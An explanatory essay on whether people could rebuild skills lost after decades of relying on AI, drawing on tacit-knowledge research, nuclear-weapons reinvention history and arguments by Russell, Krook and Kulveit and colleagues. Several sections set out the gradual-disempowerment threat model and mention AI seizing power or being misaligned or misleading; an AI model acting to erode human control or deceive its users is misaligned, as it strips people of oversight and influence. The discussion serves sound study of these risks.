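# Could people rebuild expertise lost through long reliance on AI?

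## What expertise is made of and what counts as recovering it

Expertise can fade in a society as it does in a person. When people leave a task to machines for long enough, those who once did it stop practising, retire and die, and the firms that supplied them turn to other work. Whether people could later do the task themselves again depends on what the old practitioners knew and how much of it their successors could recover without them.

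Suppose that AI systems have designed, built and maintained most things for several decades, and that the society relying on them decides to do without them. To run a single waterworks, the new operators need drawings of the pumps and a table for dosing the chlorine, which they can probably find. They also need to recognise the sound of a bearing about to fail, and to know why somebody once fitted a valve that looks redundant. When a pump housing cracks, they need a foundry that can cast another, and the foundry needs alloys and pattern-makers. Hospitals, power stations and chip factories pose the same problem with far more parts.

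We also assume that people are free to try to rebuild lost expertise. No AI system resists handing work back to people, no government forbids it, and AI may even still be available to answer questions. The remaining obstacles are what people don't know and the years and money it takes to learn it.

Nobody has yet lived through decades of such reliance, but AI already does a good deal of skilled work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that can analyse scientific data, build a website, and install, test and troubleshoot software on its own. People still check much of the output, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and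 Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that this checking has become a bottleneck for AI coding agents.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The drawings and the dosing table are explicit knowledge, which people have put into words, numbers, drawings or code so that others can store and copy it without its author. The ear for a failing bearing is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in themselves and their practice, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes very similar definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who used them to study nuclear weapons. Carrigan adds that people can gain tacit knowledge by practising or by learning from somebody who already has it, and that learning from somebody works best face to face.

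The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical study of the concept, criticizes Polanyi's slogan for leaving open whether we merely cannot tell everything at one time or whether there are things we could never tell. The difference matters for a society planning ahead, because experts could still record what they have not yet written down before they retire, whereas knowledge they could never write down will last only as long as people go on practising and teaching it.

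Asking the last experts to explain what they do would not capture everything they know. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi as writing that an apprentice who watches a master at work unconsciously picks up rules of the art that even the master does not explicitly know.

Small gaps in knowledge can stop a well-informed project. In Carrigan's account, Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges to enrich uranium, but a significant number of the machines went out of balance and broke up, and at first nobody could see why. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and minute traces of sweat and skin were enough to destroy a centrifuge turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers discovered the cause and the solution, fabric gloves, on their own through trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges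 and probably some weeks of work.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Knowledge about the gloves is tacit for a different reason than the ability to recognise a face. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit, and each kind calls for a different remedy.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences". For example, a family recipe might leave out resting the dough because the cook never imagined anyone skipping it. The centrifuge gloves look like another example. A living teacher, meaning someone who still has the skill and can pass it on by demonstration and correction, can reveal such knowledge gradually, and then anyone can write it down.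 Without a teacher, people have to discover each omission through the problems it causes. That was manageable with the gloves, but it would be much harder where a single mistake wrecks a reactor, or where a process has hundreds of interacting omissions.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi explained the physics of balancing. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α. No person can ride by working this out. A robot with faster reactions might, so Collins considers the skill a little less tacit than Polanyi made it seem. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success with the formula is a fact about the task of cycling and changes nothing about what a human cyclist knows. The objection seems right for the question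 of recovering expertise, because a society whose machines all ride bicycles may have a complete explicit account of cycling but no person who can ride. People recover somatic knowledge by practising, and a written account or a teacher can at best shorten the practice.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding through city traffic also takes a feel for what other road users expect, which differs between cities and which people absorb by living among those who have it. Collins uses the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can take over. Somebody still has to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and be good bread, and that standard belongs to the community that bakes and eats it. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can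 foresee". The essay predates today's language models, so it doesn't address how much collective knowledge machines have since picked up. People who wanted to recover lost collective knowledge would still need a working community of practitioners where newcomers could spend time. If none survived, they would have to form one, and its standards might well differ from the old ones.

Real skills mix all three, as Collins stresses, and the three feel alike to the person using them. A team that cannot get a process to work therefore cannot easily tell whether it lacks one sentence of advice or several years of practice.

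The most instructive example comes from Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a study of physicists trying to repeat a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A crystal's Q indicates how slowly it stops ringing after being set vibrating. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

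The Glasgow group visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. The Glasgow physicists spent three more weeks on their own trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left with them, which turned out to be a poor one. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week of work the group measured a Q above 100 million.

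Much of what the Glasgow physicists learned from the visitor was mundane. He pumped the air out for half as long as they did and saved the best vacuum for the final run. He hung the crystal on a very short loop of fine silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used. The thread needed grease, and the Moscow team's book recommended pork fat, but no written instructions could specify how much to use. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists discovered that only some of them had the right skin for this. Above all, they learned patience. They would have accepted a reading after a morning of identical results, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days.

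Collins blames tacit knowledge for "at least some" of the 20-year delay, but Western physicists also doubted the Russian figures and had weak ties with the people behind them, so the 20 years should not be read as the time it takes to replace missing know-how. A teacher was not strictly necessary either. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. These are cases of reinvention, which means recovering a capability through new research and trial when people cannot simply copy the old method.

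Unlike the first inventors, reinventors have the advantage of knowing that the thing can be done. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without having heard of one that did. It also helps to know how hard the job was. Collins suggests that experimenters publish how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many a success takes now, so that later experimenters can tell a normal run of failures from a hopeless one. Experts could leave such a record with very little effort.

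### How expertise goes missing

What a society has left to build on depends on how it lost the skill. Deskilling happens when people stop practising a skill they once had. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as a regression through disuse. Researchers have begun to measure deskilling among professionals who work with AI. Deskilled people can often build on what they learned before, because relearning a skill tends to take less time or effort than learning it did. Psychologists call this difference savings in relearning.

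Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. In *AI In Dental Education*, Quinn (2026) discusses students who let AI produce their diagnoses and treatment plans. These students may appear fluent but lack the knowledge to treat a patient unaided or to recognize a wrong answer that is stated confidently. Quinn grants that the argument is still largely theoretical and that the early evidence comes from outside the clinic. If it is right, these students would have no earlier learning to make retraining faster, and someone would have to teach them from the beginning.

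One person can be deskilled in some tasks and never-skilled in others. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may meet a kind of case for which they never formed a mental pattern. Over a few decades, deskilling in a profession also turns into never-skilling, even if the technology changes no further, because the people who once had the skill retire.

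Expertise can also disappear while individuals keep theirs, if the organisation around them breaks up. A foundry's moulder, metallurgist and pattern-maker may each remain competent in new jobs in different towns, but customers can no longer order a pump housing from them. Some institutional memory is lost too, meaning what an organisation knows through its records, routines and long-serving staff, including the reasons for its practices. The operators puzzled by the redundant-looking valve have lost some of this memory. Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira (2012), in *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss*, argue that know-how passes through ties between individuals, such as master and apprentice, so the knowledge may eventually be lost when those ties dissolve. The risk is greater where nobody has recorded or standardised the work and where staff turn over quickly. To repair this kind of loss, people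 have to rebuild the network, because retraining individuals will not restore the ties between them.

Removing an AI system does not reverse any of these losses. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations that withdraw a system tend to assume the old human capability will return, but the skilled staff, the tacit knowledge and people's confidence in their own judgement may all have gone. Staff can also keep using the system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice. Frimpong bases this mostly on reasoning about mechanisms. One of the paper's two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and dropped, and Frimpong concedes that there is no verified account of how it affected the company's later hiring.

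### Levels of recovery

People who disagree about whether a society could regain a capability may have different achievements in mind. Three are worth keeping apart:

- Recovery of the product. People can again make the thing or do the job, by any method.
- Recovery of performance. They can do it at the old cost and with the old reliability.
- Recovery of understanding. They know why it works well enough to repair it when it fails in an unfamiliar way, and to improve it.

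People can have the product with very little understanding, so these do not have to come in a fixed order. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser already running in the United States. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone. Some of those who succeeded had copied a design in which the lead at the top was short, without knowing that the lead's electrical inductance mattered. Their lasers worked, but a builder who lengthened the lead might have had a laser that failed and no idea why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* treats the episode as a puzzle, because if nobody knew about the lead it is hard to see whose knowledge it was. The episode matters for recovery because a working specimen can preserve a solution that no person or document contains, and a society that gave up AI after decades of using it would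 have many working specimens.

Violins show the opposite combination. The makers of Cremona, among them Antonio Stradivari, did their most famous work in the early eighteenth century, but musicians recognised its full value only about a century later. By then, violin makers had to rediscover the methods. Cattani and colleagues report that makers today say they know more about building violins than anyone ever has and can reproduce the Cremonese instruments, which would mean that both the understanding and the product are back. Many performers believe that this understanding has not enabled makers to reproduce the instruments, or has done so only in part. Makers have a strong incentive to try, with prices in the millions. The disagreement is partly over who decides whether two violins are the same, much like the baker's question about good bread.

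At the level of performance, a recovery can look complete and still disappoint. If the waterworks gets its pumps from a revived foundry at five times the old price, and they break down twice as often, the town still has water. Whether that counts as success depends on what the town needed. It may be enough in an emergency, but society would be much poorer if every industry recovered on those terms.

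The old cost here means what production cost when people still did the work themselves, because by the time people try to recover the expertise, AI systems may be producing things more cheaply than any human industry ever did. A product that AI systems designed from the start has no human record to compare with.

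## The case that the loss would be permanent

People who fear that expertise could be lost for good are mostly worried about whole civilisations. They want to prevent dependence on AI, so they say little about whether a dependent society could recover. Taken together, their arguments still make a serious case that it could not.

### Russell on the chain of teaching

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that, until now, civilisation could continue only if each generation re-created it in the minds of the next. He estimates that the more than 100 billion people who have lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Writing helped, but people still had to learn what was written. In GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, a transcript of interview excerpts, he says of civilisation that "the books can't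 run it for us" and describes an unbroken chain of tens of thousands of generations.

People can now put knowledge into machines that act on it without any person understanding it, so the practical reason to teach the next generation disappears. Russell expects the process to be "very hard to reverse" once that happens. He describes a tragedy of the commons, in which people each act sensibly but together ruin something they all depend on. A student deciding whether to spend ten years becoming an engineer can see that machines already do the work better and that one engineer more or less makes no difference. If every student reasons this way, there will soon be no engineers.

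Russell doubts that people would go on learning out of habit, curiosity or ambition. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview, he argues that societies hand out grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because they have needed competent people. He doesn't think scientific curiosity comes naturally, since it took thousands of years of culture to produce. If learning no longer serves a function, he thinks the culture around it might decay very rapidly "unless we take steps to avoid it".

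Well-designed AI might take some of those steps for us by refusing to do everything, as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) doubts that people would put up with this for long. Exertion is tiring, so they may choose to build systems slightly more helpful than is good for them, a slope he calls "very slippery indeed". Both the book and the essay point to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine meets every human need. The people inside it understand it less and less, until their engineering becomes ritual incantation and they cannot stop the machine from breaking down.

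The figure of a trillion person-years overstates how hard the damage would be to repair, because it counts the time spent teaching every past generation, including each time the same multiplication tables were taught. Teaching one generation of eight billion people for ten years each would take 80 billion person-years, and societies already spend roughly that much time on every generation. Finding teachers would be harder. Children today learn from people who already have the knowledge, but if no one living had it, they would have only records and machines to learn from.

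Russell does not call the loss permanent. As a remedy, he proposes a cultural movement that values autonomy and ability, which he compares to the military ethos of ancient Sparta, and he thinks people might need superintelligent machines to help create it. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he notes that until now people had to get out of bed or starve. He says they will have a choice in future, and he hopes they will find other reasons to get up.

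### Gradual disempowerment

The students in Russell's argument stop learning because they no longer need to. Employers and governments might also push people out of skilled work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how this could happen even if no AI system seizes power or plots with others to do so.

They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems cannot run without people. A firm that needs skilled workers has a stake in their health and schooling, and so does a state that depends on their taxes.

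AI weakens this second source of influence. As machines outcompete people in labour, decisions, art and even companionship, managers and officials at every level come under pressure to involve fewer people. According to the lay summary of *Position*, those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. A state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues liken it to today's rentier states, which depend little on taxing their people because they have income from oil or other resources.

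Losses in one area then cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to shape policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Both the law and the culture therefore shift against voters who want to protect human jobs. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process, and Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". They think it could even end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, food and energy to flourish and would no longer be able to claim them.

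Most of this argument is about influence, but one step directly concerns skill. People stop training for work that they expect AI to take, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If surgeons qualify at about 35 and retire at 65, an 18-year-old considering the career has to guess who will be operating 17 years from now, and how well the work will pay for three decades after that. If they expect machines to do it, medical school looks like a poor investment even while human surgeons are still better than any machine. Hospitals and universities face the same calculation when deciding whether to pay for training posts.

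The loss of skill can therefore begin before AI can do the work. If the forecast is wrong, the surgeons who would have trained in those years will still be missing. The shortage also gives hospitals a reason to buy whatever machines exist, which helps the forecast come true. If nobody entered the profession, the youngest surgeon would be 55 after 20 years, and after 30 years nobody would still be practicing to teach new ones.

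The same reasoning would work against a recovery. In a country that has just given up AI, a student who starts long training is betting that the country will stay off AI long enough for the training to be worthwhile. Every earlier reversal of policy would make that bet look worse. A government could guarantee jobs or pensions, but students would have to trust those promises too.

Anticipatory disinvestment is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no data on it. Its size depends on what students expect and on how many of them choose a subject for reasons other than pay. People kept learning chess after the Deep Blue program beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. However, many people enjoy chess for its own sake, and probably fewer would learn sewage treatment for that reason.

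### Krook on gradual deskilling

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes AI that acts entirely in people's best interests, and expects them to lose their skills anyway. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- People have free will and autonomy, and nothing could adequately compensate them for losing it.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only brings them worse results.
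- Institutions will come to favour the machines' faster and better decisions, and will resist human ones.

Skills fade when people stop using them. Krook explains this with the theory of technology dominance, which comes from research on accounting systems. According to the theory, firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, their staff lose the skills it replaces, and the loss makes them rely on it more. Krook also cites a study of wages and employment in more than 160 countries, which found that technological change since the 1950s had sharply reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers had learned these crafts on the job, so when the jobs disappeared, they had nowhere to learn them.

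The evidence on AI itself is weaker. Krook relies on a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and the work shifted from producing material to checking it. Krook concludes that abilities such as recall and comprehension directly atrophy. But the survey asked people how much effort they had made, and people can make less effort at a task without losing the ability to do it.

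Krook opens by calling the decline of autonomy "slow and irrevocable" but later claims only that it "may take a long time" for people to re-skill. To illustrate how long, Krook cites the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, in which a court gave her father control of her affairs from 2008 to 2021. The comparison suits Krook's argument about autonomy but is a poor guide to lost skill. Spears lost and later regained the authority to run her life, but she kept her abilities, touring the world and choreographing dances during the conservatorship.

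### The common argument

The parts of these arguments that concern skill fit together as follows:

1. Practice stops. Once AI does a task better and more cheaply, people no longer do it, and their skill fades.
2. Teaching stops. Few people learn a skill that has no use, and within a working lifetime or so no living teachers remain.
3. Records do not suffice. Newcomers cannot regain the skill from books, files and machines alone.
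4. Competition punishes those who retrain. Whoever returns to human work faces years of worse and dearer results, while rivals keep their AI.

Therefore, people who want the expertise back will not get it, even if nobody stands in their way.

Premise 1 has the most support. Kulveit and colleagues explain why employers would switch to machines, and skills fade with disuse. Krook's evidence doesn't establish how much skill AI users have lost so far, however. Russell argues for premise 2 from incentives, without measurements, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Critics reply that societies would notice the problem and respond while they still had experts.

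Premises 1 and 2 establish only that people would lose the skill. The claim that they could not regain it depends on premises 3 and 4, which are weaker.

Premise 3 is mostly assertion. Russell argues that paper records need readers, but a society that had decided to rebuild its expertise would have plenty of willing ones. The premise requires that these willing readers would still fail. Collins's study of the sapphire measurements supports this better than anything in Russell, though even there some groups succeeded without the visitor from Moscow.

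Premise 3 also fits poorly with Russell's picture, in which machines hold enough knowledge to run a civilisation. A pessimist has to explain why such machines could not teach people. The machines might be misleading, or they might do the work in ways no human could follow or copy, but neither Russell's argument nor Krook's depends on either possibility. But a pessimist doesn't need premise 3 to hold for every skill. Industries depend on one another, so a single component that nobody can make or replace could keep a power station shut.

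For premise 4, Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in general, competition drives out those who insist on using people. The same argument applies to retraining. A hospital that let human trainees perform its operations would have more complications and higher costs than a nearby hospital that used AI, so patients would go to the other hospital. But this requires a rival that still uses AI. If a whole country gave up AI, its hospitals would compete only with each other. Its exporters and army would still face foreign rivals with AI, and the government would have to subsidise or protect them until the retraining was complete. Competition would make recovery expensive, but it would make it impossible only if the country could not afford it.

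The premises are more convincing together. Suppose records do allow people to relearn a skill, but only slowly. Those who retrain then bear the extra cost for longer, and voters or investors may lose patience before the first good engineers emerge. The next attempt starts with less money, and its students have more doubts. On this version, the loss becomes permanent because every attempt to reverse it ends too soon, even if no piece of knowledge is beyond human reach.

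### Lost skill and lost power

People might fail to take back a task because they don't know how to do it, or because they lack the authority and resources to try. We can tell which reason an argument relies on by supposing that people regained all their authority and wealth overnight. The obstacle that Kulveit and colleagues describe would largely disappear, and so would Krook's conservatorship, but people would still not know how to run the waterworks.

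The most confident statements of permanence are therefore about power. When *Position* describes disempowerment as "global and permanent", it means people could no longer influence the systems they live under. On skill and learning, Russell says "very hard to reverse" and Krook says that re-skilling may take a long time. These claims are much weaker, and they are the relevant ones for a society that is free to try to rebuild its expertise. Both are compatible with a full recovery after several decades of effort.

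The two kinds of loss are still connected, because it takes some expertise to use power well. Robert Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, asks in his introduction to the interview with Russell how children who never expect to need a job would become informed enough to work out what they want AI to do. Like the characters in Forster's story, adults who had never run anything might fail to notice a system deteriorating. They would be free to rebuild the lost expertise but would see no reason to until something important broke, and by then the last people who could teach them might be dead.

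## The case that lost expertise can be rebuilt

An optimist can expect a determined society to recover a skill even after the last people who could have taught it have died. Records would survive, as would working pumps, turbines and chips that engineers could take apart and measure. The engineers would also know that the thing can be done, and they could use modern science where earlier workers relied on rules of thumb. If people badly wanted clean water or electricity, they would pay for many failed attempts.

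Craft skill also tends to become less necessary over time. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later standardised the method, and laboratories now buy a machine. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire one of the inventor's students, but a company can now buy an accelerator.

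These examples are less reassuring if AI runs the factories. A laboratory can use a machine in place of exceptional manual skill only because somebody else knows how to make the machine. If no human does, people have to recover manufacturing skill instead of laboratory skill.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The most developed debate about whether people could rebuild a lost capability concerns nuclear weapons. The usual view is that knowledge of how to make them can't disappear, though people who want disarmament have reason to hope it can. One group of American scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

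MacKenzie and Spinardi challenge this view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They accept that the physics in textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if building weapons also takes tacit knowledge, a break of perhaps two generations could destroy that knowledge. People could still build the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent them.

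Some of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists expected an easy job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be simple once the nuclear material was available. An early plan called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists had understood the principle well but greatly underestimated the engineering.

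MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if a test came within 25% of it. They used judgment to decide when to trust the programs, and newcomers acquired that judgment by working beside experienced designers. A physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

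Some of these designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that computers could not replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but point out that the laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The remaining evidence is how long other countries took to follow the United States. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and some are approximate.

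| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow. It took longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

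Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain from repeating the American project. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it. In 1944 the British had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and the finished bomb differed from the American one.

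Buying equipment did not remove the difficulty either. Iraq began its nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of what it needed from Western companies, but it still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid that put its reactor out of use in 1981 caused some of the delay, and a shortage of skilled people also held the programme back.

### Why both sides can cite the same history

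All four of the later countries in the table succeeded, and their first atomic tests all seem to have worked. Neither a stolen description nor a team of former staff allowed any of them to match the American time, but three of the four then moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had.

The dates cannot show how much the missing know-how delayed each country. Each also had to produce its own nuclear material, which is usually a much larger job than designing the weapon, and some had far more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many years the design alone would take.

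They also give three reasons not to exaggerate the consequences of losing tacit knowledge:

- Later teams know that the task is feasible and roughly which approaches work, so they can concentrate their money.
- They can draw on related skills from other industries, such as nuclear power.
- They may be able to take a simpler route if they will accept a crude device. Nobody has shown that this would work without much skill, but MacKenzie and Spinardi cannot rule it out.

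Mackenzie and Spinardi expect that, after a long enough break, rebuilding a nuclear arsenal would take considerable effort even with detailed records. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that nuclear weapons could be reinvented, but that it would be much harder than people commonly think. Their view contradicts the idea that records would allow a quick recovery, but it doesn't support the claim that the loss would be permanent.

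Dennis similarly judges that a programme without the relevant tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that lacking it is unlikely to stop the programme.

The nuclear cases show how a capable industrial society fills a gap in its expertise, but much less about how a society could become capable again after relying on AI for decades. All of these countries already had working physicists, chemists and machinists, who lacked one specialised skill but had many related ones. Dennis notes that many American physicists of the 1930s had grown up building amateur radios, so they could already solder, read a circuit diagram and find a fault. If AI had taken over most technical work, people might have lost these related skills too.

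### The Nth Country Experiment

The optimist's best evidence that people can learn from records comes from an experiment at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California. In 1964 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth country", could develop them.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a project in which a laboratory asked three physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The participants, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, had recently received their doctorates in physics and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The project ran from May 1964 to April 1967.

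The physicists in the Nth Country study started in a university library, reading about explosives and nuclear physics. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they found plenty of material from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. Fulton's State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, describes them as working part-time and reaching a workable design in about three years. A weapons designer eventually told them that their bomb, if built, would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

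The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* reports the official conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. Dobson thought his team's big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. The team had no experienced designer to teach them, so the result counts against the idea that newcomers always need a living teacher.

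But the experiment tested only whether three people could produce a convincing design on paper. It stopped before manufacture, where the Soviet and British teams had met most of their practical problems, and left out the work of obtaining nuclear material. In its press release *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), the National Security Archive still called access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Nautilus infers that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor. That may be true of design, but the experiment gives no evidence about the know-how of production workers.

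The physicists also had some help from experts, though the experts didn't teach them. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, whose names they never learned. The designers calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists therefore got answers without having to build the apparatus, make it work or discover that they had misread an instrument. A society with no experts left would have to do all of this itself, and this kind of work is what delayed the Glasgow group in Collins's study of the sapphire measurements.

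### Keeping a capability in reserve

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) doubts that a country that gives up an activity can stay ready for long to resume it without reinventing it. But Ritchie grants the optimist's main point, that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it were determined enough to ignore the time, difficulty and cost. Disarmament can therefore only be more or less reversible.

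How reversible the loss is depends on what remains. Ritchie distinguishes between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped using or producing a technology, but the equipment, skills and organisations are still there, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the people with the skills have scattered or forgotten them, and the equipment has gone or no longer fits together. Restarting is still possible but very difficult.

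American expertise in nuclear testing declined even though the government tried to preserve it. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive required the Department of Energy to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises, and the test site kept a list of retired people it could call on. Even so, a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the teams had long since dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director at Los Alamos, who said that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Nobody has tried to resume testing, so this remains an expert opinion. But it concerns a skill that a rich government had ordered its staff to preserve, and that some of them had practised within living memory.

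How much expertise has to be recovered also matters. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes a 2010 paper by Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, who asked experts about rebuilding existing American weapons years later with workers who had never built or tested one. Some thought that doing so quickly and reliably "might scarcely be possible at all". Those weapons have compact, highly refined designs, so a country that only wanted some working weapon would have an easier task.

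The United States' response to its loss of nuclear weapons expertise is a more hopeful example. During the 1990s, experienced designers left, factories closed and senior officials lost interest. Congress became worried and ordered several studies of the loss. The government then spent heavily on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses experiments and computer simulation to keep old warheads safe and reliable without exploding any.

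Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke studied this programme in 2012. As Ritchie reports, they call it "sociotechnical repair". People rebuilt the laboratories, changed how they produced knowledge about weapons, and persuaded others that the work was still worthwhile. On this account, people continually repair expertise as it decays, so losing some of it need not start an unstoppable decline. That is good reason to doubt that skills must vanish once their main use ends. But because the repair began while many experienced people were still at work, it is better evidence that a society can prevent a loss of expertise than that it can reverse one. It also took a massive investment just to keep the warheads essentially as they were.

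Simulation can also hide a loss of expertise. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi about an earlier three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. As older colleagues left, the remaining staff trusted their calculations more and more. When testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Today's programs are far better, but the episode shows how a group can lose some of its judgment without noticing, because nothing it does in the meantime exposes the mistake.

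### Responding as problems appear

Optimists also argue that societies would act long before the last expert died. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people could respond to the problems as they emerge.

A gradual loss of power would leave people time to study it, whereas a coup or a sudden seizure of power by AI might succeed before anyone could resist. People living through the gradual loss would understand it better than anyone can today, and unless their AI systems were severely misaligned, they could use them to help solve the problem. If everyone were losing power, they would all have a strong incentive to stop it. The post therefore suggests leaving most of the work on the problem until later.

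The post is mainly about power, but its argument is also plausible for skill. A health ministry that saw applications to surgical training fall by half could pay trainees more while it still had thousands of surgeons to teach them. That would cost much less than rebuilding the profession from textbooks.

However, people have to notice that they have lost a skill before they can rebuild it, and the loss causes no obvious trouble as long as the machines work. A waterworks keeps running whether or not its staff could run it by hand. To reveal the loss, someone would have to test the staff regularly without AI and publish the results.

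Noticing the decline may not be enough either. American officials knew that both weapons expertise and test readiness were declining, but they had much more success in addressing the loss of expertise. One likely reason is that the country still relied on its warheads every day, whereas the ability to test them was only insurance. Skills that people have handed over to AI would also be insurance, and a government looking for savings might well cut the budget for teaching them.

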